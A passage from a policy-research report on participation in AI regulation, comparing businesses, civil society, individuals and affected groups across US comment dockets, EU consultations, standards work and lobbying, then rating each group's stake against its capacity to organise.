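The team then dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these. Nearly all of the other 2,125 were what the study calls form comments, and half of the 2,125 had 113 words or fewer. The team also removed unreadable files, extra attachments and copied letters, which left 2,664 comments. Businesses sent 709 of them, more than any other group.

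Most commenters on AI are individuals, but businesses are the largest group among those who meet the two-page minimum. The minimum makes sense for a study of citations, since short comments rarely have footnotes. An agency that used it to decide which comments to read would miss most of those from individuals.

The sample is also less varied than one would expect from 40 dockets. The Action Plan and the copyright inquiry together drew more than 20,000 comments, so the total of 13,698 cannot include both in full. The team downloaded comments from the site that hosts the Action Plan replies, so the Action Plan may account for nearly three-quarters of the total, and the copyright inquiry is probably missing. The 2,664 comments in the final sample seem to come from only 26 dockets.

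To compare the groups fairly, the team estimated how many sources each would cite in comments of the same length. Its model amounts to this:

expected citations = 4.01 × (ratio for the group) × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

The figure 4.01 is the expected number for a business comment of typical length. Multiplying it by each group's ratio gives the last column of the table.

| Commenter | Ratio to business | Expected citations at typical length |
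|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Civil society organisations cited every type of source more often than businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal arguments. If so, figures for companies alone understate how well industry as a whole supports its case.

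More than half of the commenters in one part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. But 38 of these 779 commenters made 55 percent of these citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Officials worried about one-sided evidence should therefore look at particular organisations, not only at companies.

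About 42 percent of the research citations were to *preprints*, papers that researchers post before peer review. The share did not differ reliably between groups, though companies often cited preprints when they cited their own research.

The study's title comes from a distinction between *issue advocates*, who use evidence to narrow the choices towards a policy they want, and *honest brokers*, who use it to keep more choices open. Tran and colleagues put businesses in the first group and civil society organisations in the second. This goes beyond their data, because they did not record what each comment asked for, and a campaign group could cite 50 reports that all support the same ban.

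### Why this counts against information capture in comments but not in lobbying

Tran and colleagues found that, among longer comments on AI, those from universities and civil society contained more research and law per page than those from companies. Nonprofits and research groups also sent about half of the organisational comments in both NTIA dockets. Both findings run against Wagner's theory of information capture, which suggests that companies would fill AI dockets with more technical material than anyone else could match.

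Even for comments, the finding is limited because it compares comments of equal length, while Wagner was concerned with volume as well as complexity. By the formula, a business comment twice the typical length would contain about 9.6 citations, slightly more than a civil society comment of typical length. Citation counts also leave out some of the evidence that companies have. A vendor that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing, yet give officials information that no charity can check.

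*DOCKET* (2026), a study that used a language model to label comments on federal rules in general, found that 63 percent of industry's comments dealt mainly with economics, while individuals' comments were spread over many subjects. This pattern may favour industry, because officials may find it easier to remember a message they hear many times. But nearly one in ten comments from individuals was technical, and half of the provisions that drew any comments drew no more than two, so an informed person who picks a neglected provision may have little competition.

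Companies can submit thin comments and still have influence through lobbying. Tran and colleagues write that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. A company that can explain its position to officials in person has less need to prove it in a public comment, so thin comments may even indicate good access. For a charity, a comment may be the best opportunity it gets to make its case. Each side may be putting its effort where it can achieve the most, but the evidence doesn't show whether lobbying or commenting has more effect.

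### People who are hard to find in the dockets

Individuals submit most of the comments on AI dockets, though most of the detailed ones come from organisations. Artists appear in both groups. They often know that developers have used their work, and many have colleagues, unions or professional groups that can tell them about a docket.

Some of them also had help with writing. Tran and colleagues print two nearly identical letters, one from an animation artist and the other from a small-business owner with clients in entertainment. Both senders call themselves "an everyday American" and accuse technology companies of threatening jobs or small businesses by asking for exceptions to copyright law. This looks like a *mass comment campaign*, in which one organiser prompts many people to send the same or nearly the same comment. The letters may still express what the senders think. But distributing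 a template takes some organising capacity, so a large number of individual comments can be a sign that a group already has it.

Rejected job applicants, people who have lost benefits and tenants turned away by screening software are much harder to find among the commenters. None of these studies counts them separately. Some may be among the 110 or so people who told NTIA about a personal harm, but others could not have reported one because they did not know that software had assessed them. Data workers abroad are probably rarer still, since Aaronson found only four individuals from outside the United States in the open-models docket.

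Advocacy groups raised some of the concerns of people harmed by AI. In its reply to the request for comment on the Action Plan, the Leadership Conference listed lost job opportunities, refused loans, wrongful arrests and barriers to housing among the harms AI had already done. Workday, which sells hiring software, replied to the same request on its own behalf. An official who wanted to know how hiring software affects applicants could have read both submissions, but would have struggled to find one from an applicant.

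## Who takes part in making the EU's AI rules

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options before any law exists, and asked the public how the EU should regulate AI. It received 1,215 replies by the June deadline, according to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Individuals sent 406 of them and companies and business associations sent 352. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs), consumer groups and unions sent 160, academic and research institutions 152, public authorities 73 and others 72.

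Individuals were the largest group in 2020, with a third of the replies. Three years later, individuals sent 87 percent of the comments on NTIA's first request. Part of the difference may be timing. In 2020 few artists had seen software imitate their work, so the people who later commented in the United States had less reason to write.

### What businesses and other groups wanted in 2020

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, used the White Paper replies to measure how far businesses disagreed with other groups. They excluded 460 replies that did not identify the sender, 119 from organisations outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. They expected businesses to worry less about AI than other groups and to want looser rules. They expected both gaps to be wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, where firms have more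 to gain and other groups have probably seen more harm.

The Commission had asked respondents to rate six possible problems with AI, such as discrimination or danger to safety, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Respondents used the same scale to rate six requirements that a law might impose, such as human oversight and record-keeping. The team averaged each respondent's ratings within each set to give one score for concern and one for strictness. For each group, the table gives the number of replies and the average scores that the team's statistical model predicts.

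| Type of respondent | Replies | Concern about AI | Strictness of rules wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Unions, public authorities and others | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

The results matched all four expectations, but the gaps were modest. Businesses scored about half a point below NGOs on strictness, but still well above the middle of the scale. A business in the country with the weakest AI sector would score about 4.4, and one in the country with the strongest about 4.1. Science|Business, a news service, similarly reported that a slim majority of the companies that replied wanted new legislation for high-risk AI.

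These scores probably understate the disagreement. A company can rate human oversight "very important" and then argue for years about what counts as oversight. Most other groups also scored so close to the maximum of 5 that they had little room to go higher, however strict a law they wanted.

The 52 technology businesses in the study seemed less worried about AI than the other businesses, though the evidence for this was weak, and they wanted rules of about the same strictness (4.06 against 4.22). Tallberg and colleagues take this to mean that technology companies favour laws as strict as other businesses do. With so few technology companies in the sample, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

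The researchers could not work out how well the respondents represented everyone with a stake in AI, because nobody has a list of those people and organisations. In earlier research on EU consultations, some scholars found that the Commission had managed to limit bias, while others found that business dominates, especially on technical subjects that get little attention. In their own sample, the researchers saw no serious imbalance except a large number of groups in Belgium, where many organisations keep an office for lobbying the EU.

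One of those groups was PICUM, an NGO that works on behalf of undocumented migrants. It told the Commission it was worried about AI in policing and immigration control. Few undocumented migrants would put their names on a government questionnaire, so officials may hear about these uses only from organizations that represent migrants.

### Harder questions, fewer individuals

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 and took feedback until August 6. It received 304 submissions, according to the legal news site JD Supra, a quarter as many as the White Paper had drawn. Tech Monitor noted that this was still far more than other technology bills had received. This time, people had to respond to a legal text instead of a questionnaire. The total does not show which groups had dropped out.

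Better evidence comes from late 2024, after the Act had become law. The Commission had to explain what counts as an "AI system" and which practices the Act bans, and it asked the public 88 questions about both. *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), which the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote under contract to the Commission, breaks down the roughly 380 replies, a count inferred from its percentages.

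| | White Paper, 2020 | Definition and bans, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,215 | About 380 |
| Business | 29% | 47% |
| Civil society | 13% | 14% |
| Academia | 13% | 11% |
| Public authorities | 6% | 8% |
| Citizens | 33% | 6% |
| Others | 6% | 13% |

The mix of respondents narrowed, mainly because the number of individuals fell from 406 to about 22. Among the other respondents, the business share rose only from 44 to 50 percent. Civil society kept its share of the total, but it went from one reply for every two from business to fewer than one for every three.

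The categories do not match exactly. In 2024 unions had no category of their own, so some may be under "others", and "business" includes anyone who chose "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system. Nearly a fifth of respondents said they were answering in a personal capacity, far more than the 6 percent who called themselves citizens. Many of those answering in a personal capacity were probably academics or independent experts.

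We can't attribute the whole change to the technical questions, because people also had less time to respond. They had almost four months to answer the White Paper but only four weeks to answer the 88 questions, which overlapped with the code of practice. A shorter deadline is hardest on people who hear about consultations only by chance.

The subject should have interested the public, since the banned practices include some kinds of social scoring and software that infers workers' emotions. But many respondents concentrated on words such as "adaptiveness" and "inference", which decide whether a product falls under the Act. In a report that the Commission paid for, CEPS warned that the replies might not reflect what matters to the people AI affects most.

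The replies were also spread unevenly across countries. Germany supplied 19 percent, Belgium 15 percent and France 10 percent, while none came from Bulgaria, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania or Malta. The United States supplied 25 replies, more than most member states. The Commission used the replies in drafting its guidelines, according to Malta's data protection regulator, IDPC (2025).

Many people still answer EU consultations when they hear about them. In 2025 the Commission asked for early views on a Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law covering matters such as addictive design. It received 4,325 submissions, which Euronews (2025) attributed largely to hundreds of worried gamers. Gamers already talk to one another online about the products such a law would change, while people scored by the same hiring tool have no similar place to meet.

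### The code of practice

Nearly 1,000 participants joined in drafting the code for general-purpose AI models in September 2024, by the Commission's count. They included model makers, other companies, academics, charities and groups representing copyright holders. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of large-scale risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal risk management.

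Participation was narrower in practice than the total of 1,000 participants suggests. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft in November 2024, and two more drafts followed by March. A large developer could assign a lawyer to the copyright text and an engineer to the testing text, but a charity with one person working on AI had to choose which parts to read closely or skim the whole draft.

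Companies could also raise the code with officials outside the drafting process. Technology companies often discussed AI regulation and the code in meetings with EU officials and members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The chairs were finishing the text during those months.

Copyright holders were better placed to take part than most other outsiders, since they have associations with lawyers who know the subject. Rejected job applicants had less to gain from the code, because it covers the makers of general-purpose models and not the employers who use hiring tools. The Act's rules on high-risk systems matter more to those applicants.

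### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems until technical standards or other help with compliance was ready. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several laws on AI, data and cybersecurity. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) lists the consultations held before the proposal.

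| Consultation, 2025 | Replies or attendance |
|---|---|
| Three consultations on AI adoption, cybersecurity and data, April to July | 718 replies in all |
| Call for evidence on the whole package, September to October | 513 replies |
| Panel of small and medium-sized businesses, September to October | 106 replies |
| "Reality check" workshops | 138 attendees |

Most of these numbers are not specific to AI. Only one of the three spring consultations was mainly about AI, and the call for evidence covered the whole package. The Commission describes those 513 respondents as "a wide range of stakeholders" but does not break them down by type in the proposal.

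The workshop attendance figure comes from *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which LobbyControl, a German campaign group, wrote with Corporate Europe Observatory. Both groups want tighter limits on corporate lobbying. They counted 114 companies (83 percent) and nine civil society organisations (7 percent) among the 138 attendees, a much bigger imbalance than in any open consultation with a known breakdown. They also argue that the package closely follows industry's requests, which attendance figures cannot prove.

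The workshops' format may explain the imbalance better than the difficulty of the subject. Officials held them to hear about people's experience of applying the rules, and companies are the ones who apply them. Companies could already describe the cost of preparing for the high-risk rules, but no job applicant could describe being protected by them because they had not yet taken effect. Small businesses got their own panel, but the proposal mentions no similar panel for workers, consumers or other people whom AI systems assess.

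### The standards committee

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is developing the standards that the Omnibus would wait for. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. These bodies send delegates to the committee, cast the votes and nominate experts to the working groups that write the drafts. The experts are supposed to contribute knowledge, not represent their employers, but their employers usually pay for their time.

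Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 standards committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies, while about one in ten came from civil society. Some of the consultants may have had clients outside industry, and a committee that writes engineering standards needs engineers, most of whom work for companies. But the committee also has to settle questions that are not purely technical, such as how much human checking is enough when software ranks job applicants.

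European associations for consumers, workers and small businesses can join the discussions too, and EU grants cover part of their costs. They can comment on drafts and propose wording, but they cannot vote. To change the result, they must persuade the other experts or enough national bodies.

A seat on the committee costs far more than a reply to a consultation because the work takes much longer. If an expert spends one day a week on the committee for two years, at 46 working weeks a year, that is 92 days. At €500 a day, the employer would pay €46,000, before travel and any membership fee. A careful consultation reply that takes three days would cost €1,500.

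Missing meetings also does more damage here than in a consultation. Experts in working groups settle most of the wording by consensus, using drafts that are not public. Someone who arrives late has to reopen points on which the others have already compromised. By the time the public can comment through national bodies, companies are already waiting for the standard, and a fundamental objection would mean months more work.

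A group can therefore lose its influence by running out of time and money, as in Wagner's account of information capture. Detecting this would require comparing successive drafts with the objections to them, which outsiders can rarely see. A count of the members would not reveal it.

### Meetings with the Commission

NGOs took part in 16 percent of the European Commission's logged meetings with lobbyists between December 2024 and late April 2026, according to *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026), Kergueno's analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. Of the 100 organisations with the most access, 84 represented corporate interests. The 500 most active of the more than 17,000 organisations on the Transparency Register accounted for 47 percent of the 27,523 meetings.

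These figures cover all EU policy, so they do not show who met officials about AI. NGOs make up 27 percent of the register but get a smaller share of the meetings. Companies and business associations make up 47 percent of the register. The register is only a rough basis for comparison, though. In 2025 alone, 4,112 organisations joined it, largely because new rules had made registration a condition of some kinds of contact.

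The same rules make it hard to say whether lobbying has increased. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 Commission officials have had to publish their meetings, many more than before, so the number of published meetings would have grown even if the total number of meetings had stayed the same.

The record of meetings with commissioners' personal advisers is longer. The Good Lobby (2026), which advises nonprofits on lobbying, cites an analysis of these meetings by the news outlet Table.Media. Companies had 40 percent of the meetings, trade associations had 29 percent, and NGOs had 16 percent. The NGO share was 22 percent under the previous Commission. In the office of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplifying EU law, 84 percent of meetings were with businesses or professional associations and 7 percent involved NGOs. Again, these meetings covered much more than AI.

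The closest figure to a count of AI meetings is Digital Watch's count of technology companies' meetings in the first half of 2025. The companies held 146 with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament, or about three per working day. AI was the most lobbied topic, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), which reported on research by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

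Parliament's own records are harder to use. Its members logged 63,518 meetings in less than two years, but only slightly more than half of the entries use organisations' official names. Transparency International EU, for example, appears under at least three different names, so researchers cannot reliably match the meetings to the register and work out what share were with NGOs. Members may still meet lobbyists who have not registered.

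### What companies say they spend

Technology companies and their associations declared spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, according to a 2025 count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) reports totals of €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) attributes €49 million of the €151 million to ten organisations. Meta declared €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. In the United States, Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026.

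Companies on the EU register declare one yearly budget for all their lobbying, so none of these figures shows spending on AI alone. Meta's €10 million, for example, also covers privacy, advertising and competition law. American organisations likewise report one total each quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral had recently arrived in Brussels and contributed to the increase, but most of the money came from much older companies with many other interests.

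In 2026 the same two campaign groups put the technology industry's lobbying spending at €73 million. This was about half their 2025 total because it covered only the 23 companies and associations that declared at least €1 million each, while the 2025 total covered all 733 digital companies and associations on the register (TechCentral.ie, 2025). Those 23 had raised their declared budgets by 58 percent since 2020. Amazon's rose from €1.75 million to €9 million and Apple's from €2 million to €8 million.

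Even like-for-like budget comparisons are rough. Companies declare a band, such as €100,000 to €199,999, and the researchers used the bottom of each band in the 2026 count. A company whose budget rose from €199,000 to €201,000 would therefore appear to have doubled it, while a rise from €101,000 to €199,000 would not show up. Registrants update their entries once a year, on no fixed date, so a single count mixes spending from different periods.

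Some entries are also plainly wrong. The European Biogas Association declared a lobbying budget of less than €100,000, but also €156,000 in payments to outside lobbyists. In 2025, a complaint to the register by LobbyControl and its partner led to changes worth €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million was spending that companies had left out. The rest was reductions and deleted entries. This suggests that overstatement involves more money than under-reporting, which LobbyControl and its partner present as a significant problem. Register staff check some of the data, but signing up is voluntary and they cannot fine anyone for a false figure.

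Since September 2021, organisations that call themselves non-commercial have declared their whole budget and main funders in the EU's lobbying register, instead of a lobbying budget. This is the most serious gap in the data for comparing companies with the groups that oppose them. An NGO's figure may include research, legal advice and rent, while a company's is supposed to cover only lobbying. For example, the register lists Meta's declared spending on EU lobbying but has no equivalent figure for BEUC, the European consumer organisation that answered the Commission's 88 questions.

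## Harm compared with capacity to organise, group by group

Lobbying reports and consultation records show which groups are missing from AI policy, but not how much those groups have to lose. An advocate's silence matters more when people could lose their homes than when they face a small nuisance. Comparing groups therefore requires evidence of both how much each could lose and its capacity to organise.

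### How to compare the groups

A group's stake depends on how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how good the evidence is. Its capacity to organise depends on whether its members know about the harm, already have organisations and money, appear in the public record, and have *legal standing*, meaning that a court will let them sue over the harm.

Scoring each group out of five and adding up the marks would be misleading, because the ranking would depend on the marks someone chose for severity and for the number of people affected. *Inescapable AI*, a report by TechTonic Justice, an advocacy group for low-income Americans, estimates that child welfare agencies use AI to predict neglect for at least 72,000 low-income children. It also estimates that 73 million low-income people are exposed to AI in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. A bad prediction could help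 to take a child away from its parents, while a bad Medicaid decision might mean anything from a delay to the loss of care at home.

Catastrophic risk makes harms from AI even harder to rank, because the ranking would depend on a probability that nobody can measure. A 5 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today means 400 million expected deaths, more than any other harm from AI could plausibly cause. A 1 in 10,000 chance means 800,000.

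Groups with lawyers and researchers produce better evidence of their own losses, so thin evidence can mean either that the harm is small or that the group is too poor to document a large one. It is therefore safer to rate harm and capacity to organise separately, and to accept that some groups cannot be ranked.

### Creators and the companies that own their rights

The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT appeared, the monthly earnings of freelance writers and editors on the job site Upwork fell about 5 percent relative to those of freelancers in less exposed work. This is one of the better-documented losses from AI, though the study covers only one website and the period soon after the launch. Other creators object mainly to developers copying their work without permission, whether or not they have lost money yet.

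Creators know about the problem and have organisations to complain through. Generative AI was the main issue in the 2025 advocacy of the Authors Guild, an American writers' body (Authors Guild, 2026). O'Brien reported for the Associated Press, in *Please regulate AI*, that country singers, romance novelists, video game artists and voice actors wrote to the Copyright Office in 2023. Universal Music, the New York Times and the Associated Press itself raised similar concerns.

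Creators, record companies and film studios agree that AI developers should not take creative work for free, but they do not have the same stake. Musicians, artists, publishers and others had brought at least 41 lawsuits against AI companies by early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. Only a copyright owner can sue for infringement, and the owner is often a record company or film studio. If a record company settles by licensing its catalogue to the developer, the musicians' share depends on their contracts, and a session player who took a flat fee may get nothing.

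Some television creators fear their own employers. The showrunner Lilla Zuckerman told the Copyright Office that Hollywood should declare war on AI before "greedy and craven companies" took the human talent out of entertainment. A studio that wants payment for its old films may also want to use AI to make new ones with fewer writers.

Lobbying budgets in music differ widely. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, and the Motion Picture Association spent $690,000, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025). The Recording Academy (2026), a membership body for music professionals that runs the Grammy Awards, reported spending $120,778 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026.

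The two music bodies lobby for much the same AI laws. The Academy's filing and the RIAA's *Lobbying Report* (2026) both list the NO FAKES Act, which would let people control digital copies of their voice and likeness, and two bills on disclosing which works developers train on. The Academy also lists songwriters' pay, visas for touring artists and a bill to limit the use of rap lyrics as evidence in court. The RIAA's report names Sony and Universal as foreign owners with an interest in its lobbying and says that both want to protect sound recordings.

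CalMatters' *Recording Industry Association Of America* lists the RIAA as an opponent of California's AI Transparency Act and of a separate bill on labelling the origin of digital content, but doesn't give the RIAA's reasons. The RIAA may have objected to the drafting, or record companies may not have wanted labelling duties. A musician who wants listeners to know which songs were made by AI could disagree with the RIAA's position.

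### People at work

Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 of the about 1.2 million job cuts they announced in the United States in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The count relies on employers' own explanations, and some would rather cite AI than admit to weak sales. It also excludes jobs that companies never advertise because software now does the work.

Many more people keep their jobs but are managed partly by software. TechTonic Justice estimates that employers use AI to hire, watch, manage or evaluate at least 24.4 million low-wage American workers, and that AI sets the pay of another 8 million who do full-time gig work. These estimates include everyone exposed to AI decisions, whether or not the decisions have hurt them. Some workers may even be better off with a scheduling program than they were with their last manager.

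Unions represent workers, but only about one American employee in ten belongs to one, and gig workers classed as independent contractors have no federal right to bargain collectively. Union members can have a lobbyist argue for them. According to CalMatters' *Screen Actors Guild*, Shane Gusman, a lobbyist for the film and television performers' union SAG-AFTRA, testified before three California committees on three consecutive days in April 2026, including the committee on privacy, digital technologies and consumer protection.

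Voice actors and call-centre workers can both lose work to synthetic voices. Voice actors have a union that follows bills on the subject, and studios and record companies want some of the same protections, while most call-centre workers have neither a union like this nor companies that share their interests.

### People judged by automated systems

In September 2025 the Australian government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to victims of Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people on welfare. Few harms from automated decisions are better documented, because a royal commission investigated the scheme and a class action put a dollar figure on the harm. But Robodebt averaged people's incomes with simple arithmetic, so it counts as AI only under a very broad definition.

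TechTonic Justice uses a broad definition too. It concludes that AI decides some basic aspect of life for essentially all of the 92 million Americans with incomes below twice the federal poverty line. This includes 42 million people in the food assistance programme SNAP and 39.8 million in households whose landlords use background screening. These counts overlap, so they cannot be added together.

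TechTonic Justice's figure of 92 million is best read as an upper limit on how many low-income Americans automated decision systems could harm, because these systems can also help people. For example, states must try to renew people's Medicaid cover from data they already hold before asking for paperwork, and an automatic renewal can keep a sick person insured. No agency publishes a count of wrong decisions across benefits, hiring, credit and housing, so the true figure could be a small or large fraction of 92 million.

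American law bans discrimination in hiring, lending and housing, and people who lose public benefits can usually appeal. But someone who doesn't know that software played a part in the decision is unlikely to use these rights.

Advocacy groups do most of the lobbying of Congress on their behalf. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Color Of Change* shows that this racial justice group lobbied on the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 and on bills covering facial recognition and online platforms. On the industry side, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed two California bills, one on automated decisions and one on registering AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *Computer And Communications Industry Association*.

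### Children, parents and the targets of sexual deepfakes

At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, according to UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026). The estimate comes from household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. In the worst-affected countries, one child in 25 said this had happened to them. That is about 40 children per survey, so the likely range is roughly 3 to 5 percent, before allowing for how the researchers chose households. The total may well be too low, because some children will have kept quiet and others never saw the image.

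Children cannot vote or easily sue, but politicians listen to their parents. In September 2025, parents who blame chatbots for a child's suicide testified before a Senate subcommittee. Charities such as Common Sense Media, which reviews films and apps for families, had worked on children's media for years before chatbots arrived. Lobbyists for Meta and the Motion Picture Association also list children's online safety among the subjects they work on, though they may want quite different rules from the parents. The Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed a 2026 California bill on children's safety with companion chatbots.

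Adult targets of deepfakes have less support from organised groups. From December 31, 2025, to January 8, 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to post more than 4.4 million images, many of them altered photographs of women. At least 1.8 million were probably sexualised images of women, according to an estimate by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number at just over 3 million.

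Much of the gap comes from what each count includes. The Times counted only women, used AI models to sort 525,000 images, and checked a selection by hand. The Center also counted men and children, included people in swimwear, and covered a slightly longer period. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, about one in 200, and from that estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained only 101 such images, the estimate could be off by several thousand either way.

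Neither count measures how many people the images depicted. On Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest sites of its kind, researchers found 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people in 2023, or about 11 per person. If users of X also targeted the same women repeatedly, there could be far fewer victims than images. Some victims were musicians and actresses with agents and lawyers, but others appeared to be ordinary users.

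Women could at least find the sexual images Grok made of them on X, because Grok posted them publicly. One woman replied, "Immediately delete this." When someone makes an image in a private app, they may show it to a whole school before its subject hears of it. After X restricted Grok's public account, people could still make sexual images privately on Grok's own app and website.

Groups that speak for these women can face legal costs and blocked research. Elon Musk, who owns X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its earlier research into hate speech there. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that wants the European Commission to do more. The targets entered one congressional record through the work of journalists, when the Times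 article became part of the file for a House Judiciary Committee hearing on February 4, 2026.

Some of these women's strongest allies in Washington are lobbying for their own reasons. The NO FAKES Act would cover everyone's voice and likeness, not just performers', and the RIAA has promoted it as protection for all Americans. But record companies mostly need protection from cloned singers, so their lobbying would help an ordinary woman only as far as the bill's final wording also fit her case.

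### Neighbours of data centres

Data centres raised the cost of one year's reserve generating capacity in the PJM electricity market by $9.3 billion, according to a 2025 estimate by PJM's independent market monitor. That is about $140 for each of the roughly 67 million people the market serves, although businesses pay part of it. The estimate is firmer than most estimates of harm from AI because the monitor had the auction data and could rerun the auction without the data centres, but it covers only one part of an electricity bill.

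Few of the people who pay higher electricity bills because of data centres live next to one. A family 300 miles away may pay the same higher bill as the neighbours without ever connecting it to a data centre. Neighbours can hear the fans and see the diesel generators, and they can complain to a local planning board and meet one another at its hearings. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 142 groups in 24 states organising against data centres by early 2025.

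These groups are strongest in local politics. In Washington, they face more than 400 lobbyists who mentioned data centres in 2025, and new alliances such as the AI Infrastructure Coalition. A former senator and a former congressman lead the coalition, and Tanglis and O'Grady list Meta, Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil and the power company Duke Energy among its members. A residents' group that wins at the planning board may still lose on the federal rules that determine who pays for new power lines.

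### Data workers abroad

A Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for the contractor Samasource, according to reports filed in a Nairobi court in late 2024. Time reported in 2023 that Samasource had also hired workers to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI, some for less than $2 an hour. The diagnoses are serious evidence about the people examined, but everyone examined was suing, so the condition could be much less common among moderators overall.

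Data labelers and content moderators understand their stake better than almost anyone, since they see the material every day. Kenya now has a Data Labelers Association, and Kenyan judges have allowed moderators to sue Meta there. Both give workers influence in Nairobi, but many decisions about suppliers and training data are made in California, and the rules that might bind AI companies are made in Washington and Brussels. Very few individuals outside the United States commented in the American docket on open models, and a worker who signed a confidentiality agreement would take a risk by describing the job in public.

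### Future people

Nobody has yet died in an AI catastrophe, so the evidence about this risk is opinion. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent. The wording of the questions affected the answers, and people who are expert at building AI may not be good at forecasting. Still, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind have all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

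People alive now would be the first victims of an AI catastrophe, and they can vote and submit comments. People not yet born cannot vote, comment, sue or give money, which makes them the extreme case of a diffuse interest. Yet their advocates have more money than those of most other affected groups, mainly because a few rich donors took up the cause. Catastrophic risk also has its own working groups in Europe's code of practice, so future generations are in effect better represented there than rejected job applicants.

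### Stake and capacity side by side

The ratings in the table are judgements from the evidence above, not measurements. Creators and the companies that own their rights have separate rows.

| Group | Harm | Number affected | Evidence | Awareness | Organisations and money | Legal standing | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Lost income, copied work | Millions | Good for some jobs | High | Many bodies, modest budgets | Good if they own their rights | Strong |
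| Companies that own rights | Lost revenue | Few | Mixed | High | Rich | Good | Strong |
| Workers | Lost jobs, unfair management | Tens of millions exposed | Mixed | Mixed | Strong only where there is a union | Weak | Moderate |
| People judged by automated systems | Lost income, care or housing | Up to 92 million poorer Americans | Good on a few scandals | Low | Charities | Real but hard to use | Weak, mostly proxies |
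| Children and parents | Sexual abuse, self-harm | At least 1.2 million for deepfakes alone | Good on deepfakes | High among parents | Established charities | Through parents | Strong |
| Adult targets of sexual deepfakes | Sexual abuse | Unknown | Good on images, poor on people | High only for public images | Small charities, some industry help | Varies by country | Moderate |
| Neighbours of data centres | Higher bills, noise, pollution | 67 million for bills in one region | Good on bills | High nearby | Many small groups | Good in planning disputes | Strong locally |
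| Data workers abroad | Trauma, low pay | Unknown | Small samples | High | New and poor | Mainly at home | Almost none |
| Future people | Extinction at worst | Billions | Expert opinion | None | Rich proxies | None | Strong, all proxies |

A group's capacity to organise is tied much more closely to whether it was already organised than to the size of the harm, which fits Olson's theory of collective action. Songwriters, actors and record companies had associations long before generative AI, and those associations used their existing staff to work on it. People judged by automated systems outnumber artists many times over and can lose more, but no organisation already had them as members.

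Bereaved parents and neighbours of data centres had little organisation to begin with, but they were able to organise because their harms were visible and had an obvious culprit. The neighbours also lived close together. Future people can't organise and the harms to them aren't visible, but they have rich patrons. So a group without an organisation can still be heard if its harm is easy to see or if someone rich takes up its cause. Rejected applicants and data workers have had little visibility and little support from patrons.

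The table has only nine rows, chosen by hand, so it cannot establish a general pattern. It also leaves out harms that nobody has noticed, whose victims probably have less capacity to organise than anyone listed. This omission would make any link between greater harm and lower capacity look weaker than it is if the hidden harms are large, and stronger if they are small.

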